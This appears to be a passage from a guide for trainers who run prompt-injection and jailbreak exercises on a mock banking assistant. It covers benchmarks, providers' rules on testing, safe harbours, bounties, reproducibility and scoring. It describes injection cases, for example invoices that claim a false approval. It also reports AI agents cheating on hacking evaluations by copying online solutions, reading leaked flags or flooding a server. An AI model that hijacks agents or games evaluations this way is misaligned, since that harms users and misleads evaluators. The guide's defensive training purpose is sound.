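AgentDojo's tasks favour this defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's result. An agent that sticks to its first plan is hard to hijack, and on these tasks it can still complete nearly everything. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticises existing benchmarks because their tasks rarely depend on what the agent finds along the way.

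Li and colleagues built a harder successor to AgentDojo with 60 user tasks and 560 test cases, covering shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo, and involves about three applications instead of one or two. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes a legitimate instruction from outside, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in. Defences that fix the plan in advance lost much of their usefulness. With two filters that look for injected instructions, agents could complete almost no tasks.

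When Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second model remove suspicious instructions from tool results, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4o. The agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, down from 83%. AgentDojo contains few legitimate instructions that such a filter could remove by mistake, so the filter might reduce task completion more in a real office. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy.

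Another weakness of AgentDojo is its fixed set of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the environments from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but added an attacker that revises its injections based on which ones work. Many defences that had looked strong against the fixed attacks did much worse against this adaptive attacker. Other projects simulate a broader range of environments, notably the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, which has more than fifty.

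*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) still described AgentDojo as the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection in November 2026. Wang and colleagues argue that security researchers can't keep up by building every environment themselves, because benchmarks of ordinary agent skills improve much faster. For example, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, went through two major versions in July and August 2026. Wang and colleagues' software instead takes an existing benchmark of this kind, finds the places where an outsider could write something, and adds attacks. They have applied it to a set of simulated personal apps, a customer-service benchmark and Terminal-Bench.

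A trainer could do something similar by hand, by planting flaws in a working demonstration application. The agent would already have ordinary jobs to do in it, and the trainer could use those jobs to check that a trainee's repair hasn't broken anything.

Wang and colleagues also judge whether text is an attack by who wrote it and what that person has the authority to decide. A company that bills Amira may set the amount on its own bill, so an assistant that pays an inflated bill has made a mistake, but nobody has hijacked it. If the bill tells the assistant to change a payment to somebody else, the company has exceeded its authority. By the same rule, a FinBot vendor may describe the work on an invoice, but a claim that the finance director has already approved it is an attack, because vendors can't grant that approval.

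## Who can authorise an attack on which part of the target

The owner of a mock bank application can let anyone attack its tools, documents and database. But if the bank's assistant runs on a closed API model, every attack typed into the chat window also reaches a model that belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and the owner can't authorise attacks on that model on the provider's behalf.

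The trainer is also responsible for what the class does, because the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes a customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's application. The customer must not bypass OpenAI's safety measures or let users bypass them. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who breaks this rule loses that protection. Suspension is probably more likely than a lawsuit, and OpenAI can suspend a customer without notice if it considers that necessary, even in the middle of a course.

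### What the providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", as did the 2025 version. The part of the policy about using OpenAI's models to train competing ones allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only "within these boundaries". This probably means that customers may measure a model as long as they don't copy it, so a trainer would be unwise to rely on it for a jailbreaking exercise.

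Anthropic's *Usage Policy* can be misread in a similar way. It forbids bypassing guardrails "established within our products" without Anthropic's prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. It also allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but that exemption applies to the rules on breaking into computers and networks. The jailbreaking ban is in a separate list of ways to abuse Anthropic's platform. A trainer who owns the mock bank may therefore use Claude to look for flaws in its database, but still needs Anthropic's authorisation to jailbreak a Claude model inside it.

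Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, lets developers choose their own safety settings but forbids them from trying to bypass the features that block harmful content. Google may review applications with less restrictive settings. A trainer who wants an unfiltered exercise should therefore use the safety settings to reduce filtering. Google also bars people under 18 from using the API or applications built on it, so a school hacking club can't use Gemini.

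Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also prohibits bypassing safety filters, but Google "may make exceptions" for educational or scientific reasons. A course is an obvious candidate for an exception, but Google decides, so the trainer should ask before the course.

Microsoft is much more welcoming. In its rules for security testing, it encourages people to try to break out of "AI system boundaries", including by "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt". Testers must stay within their own tenant (an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) or have explicit permission to test elsewhere. If they find a flaw in Microsoft's services, they must report it and do no more than prove it exists. Microsoft also forbids extracting model weights and running automated tests that generate excessive traffic, so a trainer should limit how fast any attacking program sends requests.

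These rules suit Microsoft's own labs, which run on Azure. But the terms under which a customer bought the service still apply, so being encouraged to bypass a system prompt doesn't give a tester permission to generate any content they like. A developer's rules may still apply when a customer buys its model through another company. Anthropic, for example, applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

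OpenRouter, a reseller, has the clearest rule. Its *Red Teaming* requires prior approval for testing "AI applications and/or models" with prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a trainer needs approval even to attack their own application on OpenRouter. The request has to describe the project, the models and providers, the types of attack and the timeline. Approval usually takes five business days and is not guaranteed, and people who go ahead without it risk losing their accounts. The same four items would also work well in a request to any other provider.

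### Whether a system prompt is the provider's safeguard

The mock bank's assistant has a rule against using another customer's ID. The trainer wrote the rule and could delete it, so it is unclear whether a trainee who bypasses it has circumvented one of the provider's safeguards.

The wording of the terms gives the trainer a good argument that the answer is no. OpenAI forbids circumventing "our safeguards", and its services agreement protects "safety mitigations for the Services", meaning OpenAI's services. The agreement has a separate term, "Customer Application", for something like the mock bank. Google's ban covers features that block harmful content, and a list of invented transactions is harmless. It would also be odd for a provider to hold developers responsible for their applications but forbid them to test whether a customer can prompt the assistant to misbehave.

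The opposing argument is that an attack on the mock bank defeats the provider's training. A system prompt restrains a user only because the provider trained the model to give the operator's instructions priority, and the same wording might work on a real bank that uses the same model. Anthropic mentions prompt injection by name. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, gives prompt injections as an example of circumventing safety protections. Neither company makes an exception for a developer's own application.

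The trainer's argument seems stronger when the goal is harmless and only the trainer's rule forbids it. Anthropic's sentence supports this, because it describes prompt injection as a way of making the model "produce harmful outputs". The argument gets weaker as the model's refusals depend more on the provider's training. In the mock bank's password exercise, the model may refuse to display a password even if the system prompt doesn't mention passwords. In the petrol bomb exercise, the trainee is attacking only the provider's safety training, so the bans clearly apply.

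A trainee who gets an injection past Microsoft's prompt shields has bypassed a Microsoft safeguard, even if the injection is harmless. The trainer can avoid this by switching these filters off, unless the aim of the exercise is to get past them.

Even a trainer with a strong case that the exercise is permitted should ask the provider first, because automated monitoring may not recognise it as an exercise. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan API traffic, and Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Employees may review what the systems flag. Anthropic tells users that a blocked output is not in itself evidence of a violation.

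Permission should be in writing and name the account, the models and the exercises. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each one covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A trainer with permission for the mock bank exercise would have to ask again before adding a petrol bomb exercise.

If the provider doesn't answer, trainees can still attack the bank's tools without going through a model, but they would get no practice at persuading one.

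### Shared training ranges

A training range is a set of practice targets that many people can use, often over the internet. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval from anyone whose service "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". An application doesn't need this approval merely because a model powers its features.

The mock bank should qualify for the exemption because its users talk to a bank, and the model helps the bank answer. A range is different if the trainer gives thirty outside trainees an address where their attack programs can send any system prompt and any message. The trainees could then use the model for anything it can do. The trainer would in effect be passing on OpenAI's API, which looks like the kind of service OpenAI wants to approve.

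A bare chat exercise falls between direct access to a model and access through an application. If a trainer ran something like Microsoft's petrol bomb lab on OpenAI's API, trainees couldn't change the system prompt, but they could ask the model about almost anything. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of an application must surround a model before access stops being direct.

A trainer can make the exemption more plausible by keeping the API key on the server, fixing the model and the system prompt, and limiting the assistant to the bank's business. The choice of trainees also matters. Employees using their own company's range are probably not third parties, but strangers who pay to use a public website clearly are.

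OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to sell or transfer API keys, so a customer cannot get round the rule by handing out its key. NorthSec avoids this problem by having students bring their own keys. But each student then has a contract with OpenAI and puts their own account at risk if the exercise breaks OpenAI's terms.

### What the licence of an open-weight model allows

Running the model locally removes the provider's monitoring, but the developer's licence may still restrict attacks. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The ban also covers helping others to do so, which is much of what a red-teaming trainer does.

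Meta doesn't specify whose safety measures the clause covers. Read literally, it could include a guardrail that the trainer added, but it makes more sense to read it as covering only the safety training that Meta gave the model. On that reading, the clause allows the mock bank but rules out the petrol bomb exercise. It also rules out fine-tuning a Llama 4 model to stop it refusing, since that removes a safety measure altogether.

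Meta would be unlikely to notice any of this on a trainer's own computer, which might be enough for a hobbyist but may well not satisfy a university's lawyers.

The Llama 4 policy also requires users to disclose known dangers of their system, so a deliberately vulnerable application needs a clear warning. Under the same policy, Meta doesn't license the multimodal Llama 4 models to individuals or companies based in the European Union. Llama 4 Scout accepts images as well as text, so a trainer based in Paris has no licence to run it, even for a text-only exercise. People in the EU may still use a finished product that contains the model.

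Mistral releases Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no clause about safety measures. The licence sets conditions for redistributing the model, such as including a copy of the licence, but doesn't restrict its use. AI Goat runs on Mistral 7B, so its users don't need to ask Mistral before attacking the chatbot. The same applies to a mock bank running on a local copy of mistral-nemo. Trainees still have to obey the law.

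Trainers therefore have to read the licence of each model they use. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a family of medical models with downloadable weights. It forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters in these models and in any model derived from them, including one a trainer has fine-tuned.

Anyone who rents access to an open-weight model is bound by the host's terms as well as the model's licence. A trainer who attacks Mistral Nemo through OpenRouter needs OpenRouter's approval, though they could run the same attack on a copy on their own laptop without asking anyone.

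Commercial providers' terms also restrict how a class may repair a model. For example, trainees might want to fine-tune a local model on good refusals written by a commercial model. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs, including those from an evaluation, to train alternatives to its own models. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's authorisation. The class can write its own refusals or generate them with a model whose licence allows it.

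### Attacking a model and attacking with one

Trainees may also want a model to help them attack the mock bank, for example by reading its code or writing an exploit for its database. Commercial models often refuse such requests because criminals make them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax these refusals for approved users.

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. It has two levels above ordinary access.

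| Access | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure code review, threat modelling and general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming and developing exploits |

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reserves reduced refusals for Daybreak Red. An independent trainer therefore can't normally get the access OpenAI intends for red teaming.

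Daybreak covers work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. It does not authorise attacks on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply. A company with Daybreak Red could use a GPT model to write an exploit for the mock bank's database, but would still need OpenAI's permission to jailbreak the GPT model behind the bank's assistant.

OpenAI also forbids customers from giving outside users access to Daybreak. A company can train its own security staff with it, but a trainer can't use a Daybreak account to run an assistant that helps users of a public practice range with their attacks. Trainees from other companies would need their own access.

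Anthropic runs real-time filters that can block work on cyberattacks, but users approved through its Cyber Verification Program get adjusted filters. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to bypass the guardrails or terms of other services. Unless OpenAI has agreed, a trainee who has Claude write jailbreaks for a target that runs on an OpenAI model risks breaking both companies' rules.

### The safe-harbour proposal and what followed

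Independent researchers ran into these restrictions before most trainers did. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

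The technical promise would help a trainer more, because a promise not to sue doesn't keep an account open. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a proper way to appeal. A university with that power might also authorise accounts for its own security courses.

They report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and argue that fear of suspension pushes researchers towards milder tests. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it gives little idea of how common the problem is.

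More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reviewed what had changed by February 2025 and found that none of the seven companies they had studied offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues", and Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed flaws appropriately, but it made no explicit legal promise. If Cohere's terms still allow this, its models are worth considering for a jailbreaking course.

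The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers, who can also claim to be doing research. Klyman and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check researchers in advance, or at least when a company suspends an account. Advance review would suit trainers, who know the date, accounts and exercises weeks ahead.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks. An exemption would therefore not have stopped a provider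 from closing an account, which is what a trainer has most reason to worry about.

US criminal law is somewhat more lenient. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, getting a model to insult someone may be a safety problem without being a security flaw.

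On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text to fill this gap. CyberScoop reports that organisations adopting it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne says the text covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, but adopting it doesn't open any more of the organisation's systems to testing.

A safe harbour binds only the organisation that offers it. If a bank adopts HackerOne's safe harbour text for a chatbot that runs on Claude, researchers have a promise from the bank but not from Anthropic. The API account at risk belongs to the bank, so the bank should get Anthropic's agreement before inviting anyone to attack the chatbot.

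### What a bug bounty permits

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It can give trainees who have practised on the mock bank permission to test a real product, but only within the bounty's scope. Most of the large providers' public bounties exclude jailbreaks.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme Google launched in October 2025 also excludes prompt injections.

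Google's general terms forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection except as part of its own safety and bug testing programmes, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. This exception allows little, because Google's AI bounty, the obvious programme to join, covers neither.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty on 25 March that covers some prompt injection. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack another person's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private data, and if the attack works at least half the time. This is close to the mock bank exercise with a malicious payment description, so the bounty would be a natural next step for a trainee. If the test involves someone else's MCP server, the tester must also follow the owner's terms.

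Jailbreaks are outside this bounty too. OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them, such as its biology bounty, where accepted applicants sign a confidentiality agreement and attack a specified model. These participants have about as clear a permission as anyone can get, but it doesn't extend to their students.

OpenAI's older security bounty is harder to interpret. Under its November 2025 rules, OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks but still promises a safe harbour for research on "model issues". Those rules take precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, so a researcher could argue that they override the ban on circumventing safeguards. A trainer would find that harder to argue, because participants must keep flaws confidential until OpenAI allows publication, which is difficult in a classroom.

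Anthropic separates testing its systems from testing its models more clearly. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 14 February 2025, offers a safe harbour for finding technical flaws in its websites and systems, such as SQL injection, but excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but this does not authorise anyone to look for them.

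### Permission for each part of the target

Trainers should get permission for each part of the target separately, and tell trainees in writing which parts they may attack. This also applies when students attack each other's applications.

| Part of the target | Who controls it | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, documents, database and the trainer's own guardrails | The trainer | The trainer's |
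| An application built by another student | That student | The student's, plus whatever its model requires |
| A system prompt on a closed API model | The trainer, though the model enforcing it is the provider's | The trainer's, and preferably the provider's in writing |
| A closed model's safety training and the provider's filters | The provider | The provider's prior approval, or a bounty that covers the attack |
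| A downloaded open-weight model | The trainer, within the developer's licence | None under Apache 2.0; under Llama 4's terms, Meta's for attacks on its safety measures |
| A rented open-weight model | The host, within the developer's licence | The host's, and any that the licence requires |
| The cloud service running the application | The cloud company | Whatever its testing rules require |
| Outside websites, email services and MCP servers | Their owners | Each owner's |
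| A model that helps the attacker | Its provider | Ordinary access for permitted uses, or a programme such as Daybreak for work it would otherwise refuse |

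## Whether an exercise can be repeated and scored fairly

Two trainees can enter the same attack into the same mock banking application and get different results. Random sampling may have produced different words, the server's calculations may have differed slightly, or the provider may have replaced the model between attempts. A trainer who can't tell these causes apart may mark a trainee down for bad luck or give credit for a fix that had no effect.

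### Random choice of words

A model gives every possible next token a score. The program running it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T,

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens.

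Lowering the temperature changes how hard an exercise is, as well as how much the results vary. Suppose an attack's outcome depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model complies 20% of the time and otherwise refuses. At temperature 0.5, the chance of compliance falls to about 6%. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the attack never works, while an attack with a 60% chance at temperature 1 would always work.

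A starting number called a seed determines the sequence of pseudo-random numbers used for the draws. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the same seed should reproduce a model's output if the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions stay the same. But a seed can't keep a web page or a database unchanged. The mock bank's trainer should restore the database before each attempt and give the application a fixed date, because otherwise "recent transactions" will refer to different transactions next month.

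### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

The same request can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The lab asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

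The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. A trainee's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A trainer who tests the mock bank alone the evening before will have smaller batches than the class does.

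These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that point on. They ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The figure was about 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length and so has fewer places where a near-tie can go the other way.

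Yuan and colleagues say the order of the sums changes because of how the processor schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation, because the calculations a model normally uses give identical results when the whole batch is identical. This helps trainers who run their own server, because they can adjust the batch size.

The result of an attack can change between identical runs, even at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times each at temperature zero. The verdict varied across the five runs for 5–12% of the requests, depending on the model, and some of that variation came from the model that did the judging. In a different test, reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 12–58% of responses repeated exactly between runs at temperature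 zero, but only 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. Larsen's figure is probably higher because a request counted as unstable if even one of its five verdicts differed, and because Larsen's judge could also call an answer partial. Most changes in a response's wording don't affect the verdict, but a trainer can expect a few results in every hundred to change for no visible reason.

Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has the same weakness. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that small numerical changes also shift the probabilities the program samples from. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged occasionally across thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds.

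### When the provider retires the model

Replacing the model is a worse problem than either kind of noise, because repeated attempts average out noise but can't show what the old model would have done.

Providers let customers request a snapshot, a dated version of a model that does not change. A trainer who uses a snapshot avoids silent updates until the provider shuts that snapshot down. The table combines the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* with the company's November list and Microsoft's June schedule for Azure.

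| Model | Provider | Shutdown date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-sol |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | OpenAI | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-sol |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 snapshots | OpenAI | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
| GPT-4o, all three snapshots | Microsoft Azure | 1 October 2026 | gpt-5.1 |

If the companies kept to these dates, Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent can no longer run on the GPT-4 models its README recommends, and Microsoft's labs can no longer run on their example model. GPT-4o has three different replacements, so two trainers who follow official advice could end up with quite different exercises.

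Notice can also be short. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Trainers can check shutdown dates automatically, because OpenAI's model list now has a field for them. On Azure, the date can depend on how the customer bought the model. The accepted answer to Patel's question (2026), *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, gives 31 March 2026 for the two older GPT-4o snapshots on standard deployments, six months before the date in the table.

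Azure customers can also choose whether to be upgraded when a model version expires or to stay on it, in which case the application stops working. The upgrade is better for a live class, but the error is better for anyone comparing this year's results with last year's, because nobody can overlook it.

Providers retire other services too. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. Trainers should therefore keep the system prompt, the test questions and the scoring code in their own files.

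### What to retest after a swap

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the current and the new model before switching. The trainer should begin with routine requests to the mock bank, such as a customer asking for their own transactions.

The trainer then tries the plain request for somebody else's transactions, which the new model should refuse, and the known solutions, several times each. If the trainer has to reword the system prompt to get a sensible exercise, they need to repeat all of these tests.

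The repaired version of the bank also needs retesting. A repair to the transaction tool should still work after any change of model, but a stricter system prompt may not. If a model also does the scoring, the trainer should avoid replacing the judge and the target at the same time, because a change in the scores could then come from either.

An application that searches documents also depends on an embedding model. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so when the trainer changes this model, the program has to re-embed every document and rebuild the index. If the old and new vectors are the same length, the database may accept both without an error and return irrelevant results. Microsoft is scheduled to retire OpenAI's three text-embedding models from Azure on 15 April 2027.

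Even a correctly rebuilt index can break an exercise. Suppose a new embedding model ranks the mock bank's forum post above the managers' memo for the question about card fees. Amira's prompt then no longer contains the memo, although the access check is still missing. Trainees would report that the bank is secure. The trainer should therefore save the list of pieces retrieved for a few standard questions and compare it with a new one after every change.

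### What a saved open-weight model preserves

Anyone with a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 8B still has the same parameters, even though Microsoft scheduled its hosted version for retirement in June 2026.

But a model's answers depend on more than its parameters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical open-weight models have behaved differently at different hosting companies. Likely reasons it suggests include quantisation, the serving software and the chat template, the pattern that combines the system prompt and the messages into one text. A trainer who wants next year's class to have the same target should save the exact quantised file, the template, the version of the serving program and all its settings. "Mistral Nemo at 4 bits" is not a full description, because there are several ways to round a model to 4 bits.

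The trainer can also remove most of the variation in how the server computes. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they no longer depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a widely used serving program, now has a deterministic mode too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports fifty trials in each mode, which produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, so the rest run at nearly full speed.

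These modes address variation caused by batch size on one machine, but a different graphics card can still give different results. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation between their twelve set-ups. The model can stay in memory at 16 bits, but the calculations take longer.

Exact repetition is most useful for finding faults. When runs repeat exactly, an attack that worked yesterday will fail today only if something in the application has changed. Exact repetition is less useful for measuring how vulnerable a target is, because it gives one outcome for one wording, and adding a comma may change that outcome. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated random runs with error bars when resources allow.

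### Four ways to score

| Method | Example in the mock bank | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The trainee submits a secret string from another customer's transactions | Credits a flag that the trainee found or copied elsewhere |
| Human review | A reviewer reads the conversation | Slow, and reviewers draw the line in different places |
| Model as judge | A second model reads the conversation | Misled by the style of an answer |
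| Final state | A program checks whether money has moved | Credits the right result reached by the wrong route, and misses leaks |

Flags are easy to use and hard to guess, but they don't show how anyone got them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman looked for cheating by AI agents on Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes found the flag in solutions people had posted online. In another case, the evaluators had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file the agents could read. Agents also often tried to guess flags but never succeeded.

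CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested cheating on similar challenges in 2026. Asking the models about it was not much help. According to The Decoder, they called their own behaviour wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Human trainees can also use search engines to look up answers. The trainer can stop most copying by generating a new flag for each trainee, and should check that the flag is stored only where the intended attack can reach it.

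Checking the final state suits exercises where the attacker changes something, but it doesn't show how they did it. CAISI describes a test in which an agent had to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. A program that checks the mock bank's balances could credit a trainee who changed them through an unprotected administrator page and never attacked the assistant. It would also miss a success in the main exercise, because reading another customer's transactions leaves the database unchanged. To detect that, the program has to check the log of tool calls.

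Human review, which Microsoft used at Black Hat, doesn't need a flag, but CAISI warns that reading every transcript can take prohibitively long and that spot checks can miss rare cheating. Reviewers also need to agree on how to score answers that only partly comply. The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts incomplete instructions with warnings as harmful, but not a polite change of subject. Outside graders had to pass a ten-example quiz before they started. The researchers checked 90 of the grading assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. A trainer with several reviewers could copy the quiz in 15 minutes.

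### How far to trust a model as judge

Most large tests use model judges because they are fast. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several with human verdicts on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the purpose found 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Three general-purpose models had similar or lower false alarm rates, at 6–19% of flagged responses, but found only 6–65% of the real successes. An exercise scored by the worst of them would deny credit to nearly all trainees who broke the target.

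Gao also added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. This changed the general-purpose judges' verdicts in 39–88% of cases. A trainee who gets the model to apologise and then comply could easily be scored wrongly as a result.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports even worse results. On average, the automatic judges it tested did only slightly better than chance on answers that attacks had produced. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the human graders saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the clear refusals that any judge gets right.

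A judge's errors can also make two equally secure targets look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula

measured rate = a × r + b × (1 − r)

where r is the true attack success rate, a is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and b is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose r is 50% for both targets. If a is 90% and b is 30% on one of them, the judge reports 60%. If a is 76% and b is 16% on the other, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each.

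Rearranging the formula gives r = (measured rate − b) / (a − b), so a trainer can correct the results after estimating a and b. To estimate them, the trainer grades a sample of conversations by hand for each target, including some that the judge scored as failures. This is tedious but much quicker than grading every conversation by hand.

### How many tries a trainee gets

If an attack works with probability p, the chance that it works at least once in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of working at least once in ten tries.

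Suppose all thirty trainees in a class find this attack. If each gets one try, about six will capture the flag, and the other 24 will look less skilled even though they were just unlucky. If each gets ten tries, about 27 will capture it. With unlimited tries, nearly everyone will, and the leaderboard will mostly measure patience and typing speed.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Tries in the same conversation aren't, because the model's earlier refusal is still in its context. Tries at temperature zero aren't either, because nearly all of them give the same outcome. An average of 20% can also come from attacks with very different success rates. If two attacks out of ten always work and the other eight never do, repeating them leaves the success rate at 20%.

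Published success rates often differ because the number of tries differs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the higher score, a request counted as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower score was based on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own test, they sent harmful requests with no attack to an old Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

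Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge wrongly reports success in 5% of failed attempts, a target that resists every attempt still has a 40% chance of being marked as broken within ten attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations and keep the one that scores best.

### Ranking trainees and defences

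A fairer way to grade a trainee is to ask for their best attack in writing and run it 20 times, each in a new conversation. Suppose it succeeds eight times. The measured rate is 40%, but 20 tries are too few to pin down the true rate. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For eight successes in 20 tries, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

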